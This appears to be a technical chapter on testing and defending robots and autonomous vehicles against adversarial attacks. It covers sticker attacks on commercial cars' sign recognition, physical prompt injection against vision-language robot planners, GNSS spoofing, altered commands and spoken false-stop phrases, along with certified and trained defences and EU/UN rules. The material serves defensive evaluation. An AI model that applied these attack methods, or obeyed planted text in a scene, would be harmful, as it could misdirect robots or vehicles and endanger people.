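Success rates differ from one stage of an attack to the next. In their survey of embodied agents, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting success in planning separately from success in execution. For $N$ test tasks, let $p_i$ be the robot's plan in task $i$, $x_i^{\text{final}}$ the final state of the world, and $G_a$ the attacker's goal. The two rates are

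$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[p_i \models G_a], \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_i^{\text{final}} \models G_a],$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies" and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true. If the tabletop arm plans to sweep the cup aside in 40 of 50 tasks but the cup falls in only 15, the rates are 80% and 30%. The arm's threat model defines success as a fallen cup, so 30% is the relevant figure. The tester should still find out what saved the other 25 cups, since a different attacker might get around it.

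A tester can find out how little an attacker needs to cause a given harm by starting with the weakest attacker and adding capabilities one at a time. If the harm is a car driving through a junction without stopping, the weakest attacker may be someone who puts a bag over the stop sign. The tester can then add a printed sticker, then knowledge of the car's software, then access to its computer. But if a company claims that its robot is safe against an attack, such as printed cards, it has to test the robot against the strongest attacker its threat model allows.

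### Hiding signs from four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025), tested whether stickers from published research could hide traffic signs from cars on sale in the United States. They borrowed or rented four recent cars, which they call C1 to C4, from four of the country's 15 best-selling brands. They assume an attacker who has no access to the car or its software, and who therefore designs a sticker against a public model and hopes it also works on the car.

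The researchers rebuilt three attacks: RP2, SIB and FTE. RP2 comes from the group whose stickers had made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. They designed each attack on two public models, which gave six stickers for each type of sign. Car C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, so there were five pairings of car and sign type, and 30 combinations once each was tested with six stickers. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

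The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar model. The sticker had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, but in the other two, both against stop signs on C2, it hid the sign every time. One of those two used RP2, whose transfer rate in the original paper was 18.9%, so a product on sale can be more vulnerable than a research model. FTE had the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

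Poor reproductions of the attacks probably don't explain these failures. On the models they were designed for, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original. The cars also couldn't have gotten the signs from a map, because the researchers had put them up temporarily.

The study tested each car's complete sign-recognition system but not the closed loop. A person drove, and an attack counted as successful if the sign's symbol didn't appear on a display. The driver might still have seen the real sign and stopped.

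### Signs that stay in memory

Some of the cars kept a sign in memory long after it was hidden. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed that place. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car's position determines when the memory ends. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

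| Car and sign | Keeps the sign in memory | Stickers that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, a sticker has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, because the car can store the sign after one clear view. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is a major reason for the low success rate, which is plausible for C2, C3 and C4. It can't explain the result for C1, which resisted all six stickers without this memory. Some stickers may have failed to transfer.

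### Success at every moment or only once

Suppose a car has $k$ separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack works at each of them with probability $q$, independently of the others. An attack that hides a real sign has to work every time, while an attack that shows a false sign has to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^k, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

With $q = 90\%$ and $k = 30$, the hiding attack succeeds 4.2% of the time, and the false sign succeeds almost always. Even a false sign that works at only 10% of the moments is stored in the car's memory 96% of the time. To hide a real sign on half of all approaches, a sticker would have to work at about 97.7% of the moments.

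Real moments aren't independent. A sticker that works in one frame will usually work in the next, because the two frames look nearly the same. If all 30 moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time instead of 4.2%. The true figure probably lies between these two, and measuring it requires recording complete approaches to the sign.

Wang and colleagues' own measure allows for rates that change with distance. They divide the distance $d$ at which the car can detect a normal sign into $n$ equal segments, and measure the share of frames $f^i$ in which the attack works in segment $i$. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The success rates for hiding a sign and for showing a false one are then

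$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f^i_{\text{HA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - f^i_{\text{AA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}.$$

They applied the first formula to stickers tested outdoors against the models each was designed to attack. The table gives the share of frames in which each sticker hid a stop sign, then the calculated success rate for a whole approach to the sign.

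| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average per frame | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 48% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the car detects it at closer range. The paper's introduction describes attacks whose success rates fall from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less. Its results show this drop for the two attacks that started near 50%, but SIB, which started at 87%, still succeeds on nearly half of all approaches.

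The whole-approach figures are calculations, and they depend heavily on $t$. The parked-car experiment showed that one second is long enough to store a sign, but not whether a shorter time would be enough. At 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% for RP2 if $t$ is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. Wang and colleagues got 6.6% by averaging over assumed values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and three speeds, and the drop from 57% is large under all of these assumptions.

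### False signs

A driving system's memory of earlier detections can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The SIB paper proposed one attack that hides stop signs and another that makes a detector report a false one. When success was counted by frame on the model they were designed for, the hiding attack worked about three times as often as the false-sign attack. Wang and colleagues calculate that over a vehicle's whole approach to the sign, the false-sign attack succeeds 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On models the attacks were not designed for, the rates are 64.2% and 12.4%.

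Counting success by task can also show that a technical improvement adds little. One refinement of false signs, which uses separate patterns for long and short distances, raised the average success rate per frame from under 70% to over 80%. The success rate over a whole approach to the sign rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler sign already worked at some point on almost every approach.

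A later test on real cars fits this prediction. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested false signs on two leading brands' commercial systems. The cars passed each sign ten times. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory. The false signs, a 5 km/h speed limit and a "children crossing" warning, appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs overall. The test doesn't show whether memory explains this rate, or whether either car would have braked. The obvious crude attack to compare against would be an ordinary counterfeit of the same sign.

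The effect of making a car misread one sign as another depends on which detection the car acts on, a design choice that Wang and colleagues didn't test. If the car keeps the first speed limit it detects, the attack has to work at long range. If later detections replace earlier ones, it has to work just before the car passes the sign.

### When the loop enlarges an error

A car that remembers the signs it has detected can recover from many missed detections, but a robot arm may not recover from one wrong movement. Suppose an arm makes 200 decisions per task, each decision has an independent 1% chance of knocking over a cup, and nobody picks the cup up again. The cup then falls in 87% of tasks, which readers would not learn from a report that 99% of the model's outputs were correct.

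Small errors may also grow over a long task. Liu and colleagues argue this without measuring it, but a simple model shows when it would happen. Let $e_t$ be the robot's distance from its intended path, $u$ the error that an attacker adds at every step, and $g$ the factor by which the loop multiplies the existing error:

$$e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + u.$$

If $u$ is 1 mm and $g$ is 0.9, the robot never strays more than 1 cm from the path. After 100 steps, it is 10 cm off if $g$ is 1 and 2.6 metres off if $g$ is 1.05. A good controller keeps $g$ below 1 by steering back towards the path. A learned policy may have a $g$ above 1 when an error takes it somewhere its training data didn't cover, because it is then more likely to make another error.

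When an experiment removed a patch partway through a robot arm's task, the arm recovered less often the longer the patch had been in view, which is consistent with error growing over time. A test on separate photographs can't detect this growth, because the error starts from zero with each new photograph.

### How often researchers test the whole system

The 2022 review *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") examined 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in self-driving vehicles. Of the 63 attacks and defences it counted, 16 (25.4%) came with a test of how the whole vehicle behaved. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. Using two earlier reviews, *SoK* put the comparable share at 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech and speaker recognition. One likely reason for the gap is that a self-driving test car costs about $250,000.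 The review's main search ended with papers from 2021, so the share for self-driving vehicles may have changed.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found their 21 studies of whole-vehicle failures among 50 papers they read in full. They had already filtered the papers by title, abstract and venue, and they also dropped some for other reasons, such as attacking a sensor without involving a neural network, so the 42% share doesn't measure how common whole-system testing is. Of the 21, 18 concern cars and three concern drones. Most tests took place in simulators, and only one paper reported collisions with pedestrians.

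These papers show that some attacks still succeed when the whole system is tested. In one paper, an attacker adds false objects to the output of a car's vision software until the software runs too slowly, and the car crashes in 95% of cases. So the low success rate of stickers on commercial cars doesn't apply to every attack on a vehicle.

### Speed, light and ordinary stickers

*SoK*'s own stop-sign experiment shows why a test has to cover many conditions. It ran rebuilt versions of RP2, SIB and a third attack, ShapeShifter, against a simulated car at five speeds, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. Yet RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph, the lowest speed. The car kept tracking a sign for a limited time after it stopped detecting it, and ShapeShifter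 could hide the sign for longer than that only when the car approached slowly.

Speed should have the opposite effect on cars with spatial memory. A slow approach gives such a car more chances to detect the sign, and the car doesn't forget a detection during the approach. By Wang and colleagues' formula, testing at 5 mph made hiding the sign much harder than it would be at 30 mph. They also ran all their tests in bright afternoon sun. A sticker that failed on the car park roof might work on a street, or the reverse. A tester who doesn't know how a car stores signs has to try several speeds.

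The unattacked signs appeared on the display in all 15 of Wang and colleagues' comparison runs, so the cars' ordinary errors can't explain the two successful attacks. But two of the 14 test signs were plain and the other 12 had adversarial patterns, so the tests didn't include an ordinary sticker of the same size. Such a sticker might also have hidden the stop sign from C2. Ordinary cards caused part of the effect in the robot-arm tests.

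Covering the sign with a bag is also a useful comparison for a printed pattern. If the pattern is no more effective than the bag, its only advantage is that people may overlook it, so the test has to include people who could notice it.

### How many runs are enough

If an attack's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ failures:

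$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Each of the 28 ineffective combinations was run only three times and failed each time, so its true success rate could be as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues say they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its three results never vary, but the formula that gives the 63% limit works without variation. They also argue that more runs would probably give the same result, since each run contains many moments of detection. That argument is weak for the cars with memory, where a single detection is enough to make the attack fail.

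Their practical objection, that the light would change during a longer test, is stronger. Three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car, and they estimate that 30 runs would take at least ten. Testers can reduce this problem by alternating attacked and unattacked signs, so that both get the same mixture of light.

The overall rate of 6.67% is also uncertain. If the 30 combinations are independent, two successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. Counting all 90 runs separately would narrow it to between 2% and 14%, but the three runs of each combination always had the same outcome, so the repeats added little information. Even the wider interval is too narrow if results on the same car tend to be similar.

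Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands. While the study is weak evidence about any particular car, it is good evidence that published success rates don't carry over to commercial cars in general.

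### Signs of a weak evaluation

Several features of a published test should lower a reader's confidence in its success rate.

- All the results come from a simulator. *SoK* found an average correlation of 0.75 between simulated and real detection of one attacked stop sign over 20 drives, and considered this good enough for security tests. But two sets of results can rise and fall together while one is always much higher, and simulated camera attacks badly understated the damage to real robot arms. Liu and colleagues recommend starting in a simulator, then testing with physical sensors, then using a real robot in the closed loop, at low speed and force and with an independent emergency stop.
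- The test uses one scene or the wrong scale. For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers printed attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them from several distances and angles. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, so from 5 metres it looks as large as a 60 cm sign from 14 metres. Distances in such a test say little about distances on a road.
- The attacker doesn't adapt. Only three of the eight defence papers in *SoK* tested an attacker who tried to get around the defence. The same problem can make an undefended system look safe. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an attack whose designers took account of the car's braking, steering and sensor positions, which raised its success rate by about 70%. Someone who knew about spatial memory would likewise improve a sticker at its worst distance instead of raising its average.
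- The paper counts success by frame, or only over the best frames. One measure in *SoK* takes the best stretch of 50 consecutive frames. RP2 and SIB both scored 100% on it at 10 mph, a speed at which neither made the car cross the stop line.
- The paper doesn't say what the attacker knows or can reach. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues often had to work this out from the description of the algorithm. Without it, nobody can tell which attackers the success rate applies to.

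## Writing the threat model down and choosing defences that match it

A single threat model rarely covers a whole robot, because attackers can reach it by different routes and a defence against one route may not work against another. The table describes three attackers on the delivery robot. Its numbers are illustrative, so a team would need to replace them with its own.

| Part | Passer-by with printed material | Person with a GNSS spoofer | Someone with access to the commands |
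|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The robot leaves the parcel at number 12 | The parcel arrives at a door of the attacker's choice | The robot hits a person at full speed |
| Knowledge | Has watched a few deliveries, has a public model to practise on | The robot's make and usual route | The command format and the speed cap |
| Entry point | Text in the scene, or perception | Raw satellite signal | Internal network |
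| Access | Their own gate, before the robot arrives | Within 50 m for ten minutes, no contact | A stolen supervisor account |
| Budget | One 30 by 42 cm sheet with at most 15 words, up for 24 hours | A false position that drifts by at most 10 cm per second, 60 m in total | Up to 1.2 m/s of extra speed for two seconds, never above 1.5 m/s in total |
| Observer to escape | Residents, for 24 hours | The fault alarm and the supervisor, for ten minutes | Nobody before the collision, an investigator afterwards |
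| Success measure | Share of trips that end at number 12, compared with a blank sheet | Share of trips that end at the chosen door | Share of attempts that end in a collision above 1 m/s |

The passer-by can't tailor the sheet to a trip that hasn't happened yet. Wang and colleagues set the same limit for their patch attack on robot arms. The attacker who alters commands doesn't need to be stealthy before the collision, because two seconds is too short for a supervisor to react.

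The next table matches defences to these attackers.

| Defence | Printed material | False satellite signals | Altered commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy certified inside a norm ball | Outside the ball | Outside the ball | No effect |
| Certified patch masking | One small sheet | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on what scene text may change | Notices, but not patterns | No effect | No effect |
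| Authenticated satellite data | No effect | Forged data, but not delayed signals | No effect |
| Cross-checks between sensors | Little effect | Limit the drift | Reveal unrequested movement |
| Signed commands | No effect | No effect | Stop outsiders, but not a stolen account |
| Speed and force limits | Reduce injuries | Reduce injuries | Reduce injuries |

### What a certificate inside a norm ball covers

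Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply randomised smoothing to every observation. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the added noise, and $p$ the share of trips that the robot completes with the noise but without an attack. If the L2 norm of all the attacker's changes over the whole trip is at most $B$, the robot completes at least this share of trips:

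$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 95\%$, the guaranteed share is 74% if $B$ equals $\sigma$, 36% if it is twice $\sigma$, and 9% if it is three times $\sigma$. The attacker may react to everything that has happened so far and use the whole budget at one critical moment.

Earlier certificates covered each action separately, so a single uncertified action could leave the whole run without a guarantee. Kumar and colleagues' certificate covers the total reward, so an attack may change some actions as long as the robot still succeeds. On pole balancing and a one-point version of Pong, the guaranteed reward was higher than the reward undefended agents achieved under a practical attack. However, the guarantee didn't scale to a full game of Pong.

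Suppose the delivery robot has such a guarantee for its position readings, with $\sigma$ and $B$ both equal to 0.5 metres. In a ten-minute trip with ten readings a second, an attacker limited to $B$ could add only 6.5 mm to every reading. The spoofer in the threat model increases the position error by 10 cm every second, so the L2 norm of the errors over the trip is about 2,700 metres. The guaranteed success rate against this spoofer is practically 0%.

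The same happens with a patch. If the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels can change a single picture by 870 times $\sigma$. A guarantee of 0% means only that the theorem gives no information about whether either attack will work.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, change how the robot chooses its action. They assume that the true state lies within $\epsilon$ of the observed one and choose the action with the best worst case:

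$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{s \in B(\hat{s}, \epsilon)} Q(s, a).$$

$Q$ is the network's estimate of future reward and $\hat{s}$ is the observation. Because the exact minimum is usually too slow to compute, the method uses a guaranteed lower bound. In a simulation with one moving obstacle, it reduced collisions when an attacker shifted the obstacle's observed position. Each decision took 1.85 milliseconds instead of 0.30, which is acceptable, but the method's caution was a bigger drawback. The reward fell once $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot stayed so far from the obstacle that it never reached its goal.

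The certificate also depends on the network's estimates being right and the true state being inside the ball. If a spoofer has moved the robot's reported position by 10 metres, the software certifies an action for the wrong place. In their survey of world models, Liu and colleagues call a related problem a "predictive safety illusion", in which a safety checker's wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look certified.

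Everett and colleagues' test on Pong suggests a way to defend against attacks that fall outside small norm balls. The attacker moved the image of the ball down by a few pixels. The defence considered every position the ball could have been moved from and chose the action with the best worst case. This worked best when the largest shift it allowed for matched the attacker's. A team could treat drift in satellite positioning the same way, but a robot that allows for 60 metres of drift would probably find no acceptable action.

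Recent work has improved the certificates without removing this restriction. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have a larger certified radius. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) found that smoothing with a noise level of 0.10 reduced success without an attack to about 65% for every policy tested. The researchers therefore chose to deploy the policy without smoothing, but their certificate covers only the smoothed version.

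### Certified and trained defences against patches

A patch certificate limits the size of the altered region but not what is printed there. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, extend this idea to vision-language-action models. Their method covers the camera image with square masks, one at a time, so that at least one mask must hide the whole patch. Masks with sides of $M$ pixels, placed $s$ pixels apart, are sure to do this for any patch with sides of up to $P$ pixels if

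$$P \le M - s + 1.$$

Any of the masks could be the one that hides the patch, so the defence takes the action the model outputs with one mask, adds each of the other masks in turn, and checks whether the action stays about the same. If it does, the action is close to at least one prediction that the patch couldn't influence, and the robot can execute it with a certificate. If no mask passes, the robot uses the best candidate without a certificate.

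In simulation, the average success rate under patch attacks was between 84% and 94% for four models, and between 62% and 94% when only fully certified runs counted as successes. On a real arm, a patch cut success from nine runs in ten to four. With the defence, the arm succeeded in six runs, three of them certified. Chance could easily explain the improvement from four to six.

The certificate guarantees only that the model's actions are consistent, so the robot may still fail its task. A mask can hide the cup as well as the patch, and the model's actions may then be consistently wrong. Lu and colleagues also calibrated the test so that up to half of runs without an attack could go uncertified.

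The published procedure may need a lot of computation. With the 64 masks used in some tests, it runs the model at least 66 times for each certified decision and could run it more than 4,000 times if most masks fail. Larger patches need more masks or larger ones, and both the success rate and the certified rate fell as the permitted patch size grew.

The size limit applies to the image, so a robot can lose the guarantee by moving closer to a sticker. Suppose the limit is 38 pixels, one of the values tested, in an image 224 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. A 50 cm sticker fits within the limit until the robot is about 1.5 metres away. Two separate stickers would violate the assumption at any distance. The method also can't distinguish a malicious sheet from a real closure sign of the same size, so a robot that uses it may ignore both.

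Training against patches takes less computation to run but gives no guarantee. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) retrained the part of the model that processes images, so that a patch would draw less attention away from the gripper and the target object. In simulation, OpenVLA's failure rate under their attack fell from 100% to 25.9%. Over 2,000 trials on real robots, average success under severe patch attacks rose from 23.0% to 67.4%, with no extra computing time per decision. This is much stronger evidence than ten trials, but a robot that still fails a third of its tasks under such attacks isn't secure. Retraining on known attacks can also leave a model vulnerable to new ones, as the limited tests of the defence in *Phantom Menace* illustrated.

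### What a notice may change

Models are still easy to mislead with text in images. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and 85% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper also tested defences, including a warning in the prompt, blurred or compressed images, and a separate program that extracts the text. It tested them with text designed against the undefended models, so an attacker who knows about these defences might do better.

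*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines similar defences for robot arms. One warns the model to ignore text in the scene and another paints over all text, but both discard useful text too. A third has the same model check the finished plan in a separate call, but the checker receives the same picture as the planner and may also be misled by it. To avoid losing useful text, Li and colleagues, who worked with smart glasses, mask only suspicious text, though they caution that masking too much removes information the model needs.

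Limiting what text can do may be safer than judging whether it is malicious. In their survey of embodied agents, Liu and colleagues propose that every piece of information carry a record of its source, age and authority, and of the actions it may influence. The delivery robot could then take its destination only from the signed order, while a notice could slow the robot or send it round a closed stretch of pavement. No notice could change the delivery address, however the model interpreted it.

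That rule would stop the printed request to leave all parcels at number 12, if ordinary software enforces it outside the model. It would not stop a false "pavement closed" sign from delaying the robot, or a fake house number from making number 12 look like the right address. To guard against the fake number, the robot could compare the house number with its map position before it releases the parcel.

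### Authenticated signals and independent positions

Galileo, the EU's satellite positioning system, digitally signs its navigation data (European Commission, 2025). The service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. It is free to use, but the robot needs a receiver that can check the signature.

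The signature proves that the data came from Galileo unaltered, but not that the signal arrived on time, so an attacker who delays a genuine signal can still falsify the position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a further service, on a different signal, that will authenticate the distance measurement itself. Key parts of that service were still completing qualification when the page was published.

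OSNMA doesn't protect against jamming, as GeoConnexion notes, so an attacker can easily bypass the signature if the robot falls back on unsigned GPS whenever it loses Galileo. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* says that future versions will also authenticate GPS navigation data. Until then, the designer has to decide whether the robot may navigate by unsigned signals and for how long.

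Cross-checks with other sensors work against delayed signals as well as forged ones, but how much they help depends on the street. With the earlier chi-squared threshold of 22.7, an undetected false satellite position can move the combined estimate by at most 5 cm on a street with many distinctive features, but by up to 8.5 metres between two plain walls. A designer could have the robot slow down or use wheel odometry when the lidar position estimate becomes uncertain.

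These figures assume that the attacker controls only the satellite signal. The cross-check should therefore use a reading that the attacker can't reach.

### Commands, speed and force

Altered commands enter through middleware and networks, which few defence studies cover. In their survey of embodied agents, Liu and colleagues recommend signed messages, an identity for each device, and permissions that limit each part of the system to what it needs. They also cite work showing that ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, can remain vulnerable even with its security features on if keys or settings are badly managed.

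A signature shows which account sent a command, so it would not stop the attacker in this threat model, who has stolen the supervisor's account. Restricting what the account may do would help more. For example, if the account can stop the robot and choose its route but can't raise its speed, the attacker can't use it to make the robot go faster.

A speed limit in the motor controller works however the attacker got in, as long as they can't change the controller's settings. A fixed cap of 1.5 metres per second would still allow the attack in the table, because the attacker never exceeds that speed. A separate proximity sensor that lowers the cap to 0.3 metres per second when someone is close would prevent most of the harm. A 40 kg robot has 45 joules of kinetic energy at the higher speed and 1.8 joules at the lower one.

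For an arm, a force limit serves the same purpose by restricting how hard the gripper can press on a hand. Neither limit controls where the robot moves, so a slow robot can still deliver to the wrong door or roll into the road, and a force-limited arm can still push a cup off the table.

### Attackers who want the robot to stop

An attacker can trigger a safe stop with speech as well as by making sensors disagree. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studied robots that listen for spoken warnings. The attacker plays phrases of one to five tokens (words or parts of words), such as "stop immediately". The language model treats them as real safety alerts and halts the robot, as it was trained to do. A filter that removes such words would defeat the attack, but the robot would then ignore someone shouting because their foot is trapped.

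The robot could still stop at once, then check the alert before it resumes. For instance, it could look for a person nearby with a second sensor and move off slowly if it finds nobody. If alerts repeat without a visible cause, the robot could call the supervisor. This keeps the immediate protection but limits how long a false alert stops the robot, although an attacker can repeat the alert or stand in view.

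Supervisors' time is also limited. If each false stop takes two minutes to resolve, an attacker who causes ten an hour takes up a third of one supervisor's time. A closed-loop test should therefore count both collisions and the hours lost to false stops. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting delay, the number of interventions, recovery, and success without an attack alongside any gain in safety, because a monitor can look safe just by stopping too often.

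Stopping is more dangerous in some places than in others, so the designer should choose a safe response for each place, such as finishing a road crossing slowly. The designer should then check whether an attacker would want to cause that response.

### What the rules require

As of October 2026, the three European and international laws below call for manufacturers to consider deliberate attacks, but none sets a norm limit or a required success rate.

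Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. For cybersecurity, it requires measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Printed patches fall under the last category.

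These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems. The later date is meant for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A robot maker should check whether the amended Act applies to its machine directly or through machinery law.

The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of interference with that software. For the delivery robot, these requirements are most relevant to the attacker with access to commands.

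The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who worked from the AI Act's draft, point out that the Machinery Regulation counts only parts the machine can function without, such as an emergency stop. The draft Act also included parts whose failure endangers people. A delivery robot's navigation model would fit the draft Act's definition but probably not the Machinery Regulation's, because the robot can't drive without it.

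UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, covers the cybersecurity of cars, vans, lorries and buses. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test its protections and monitor attacks after sale. The regulation usually won't apply to a small robot on a pavement, but its list of threats, which includes forged satellite messages, is still a useful check on a threat model.

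NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, published in March 2025, is voluntary guidance. It covers the attacker goals and capabilities described earlier, as well as instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It discusses defences including adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, and warns that current defences have limits. It has no category for the physical budget of an attack, so a robot team has to specify those limits itself, in units such as metres, seconds and newtons.
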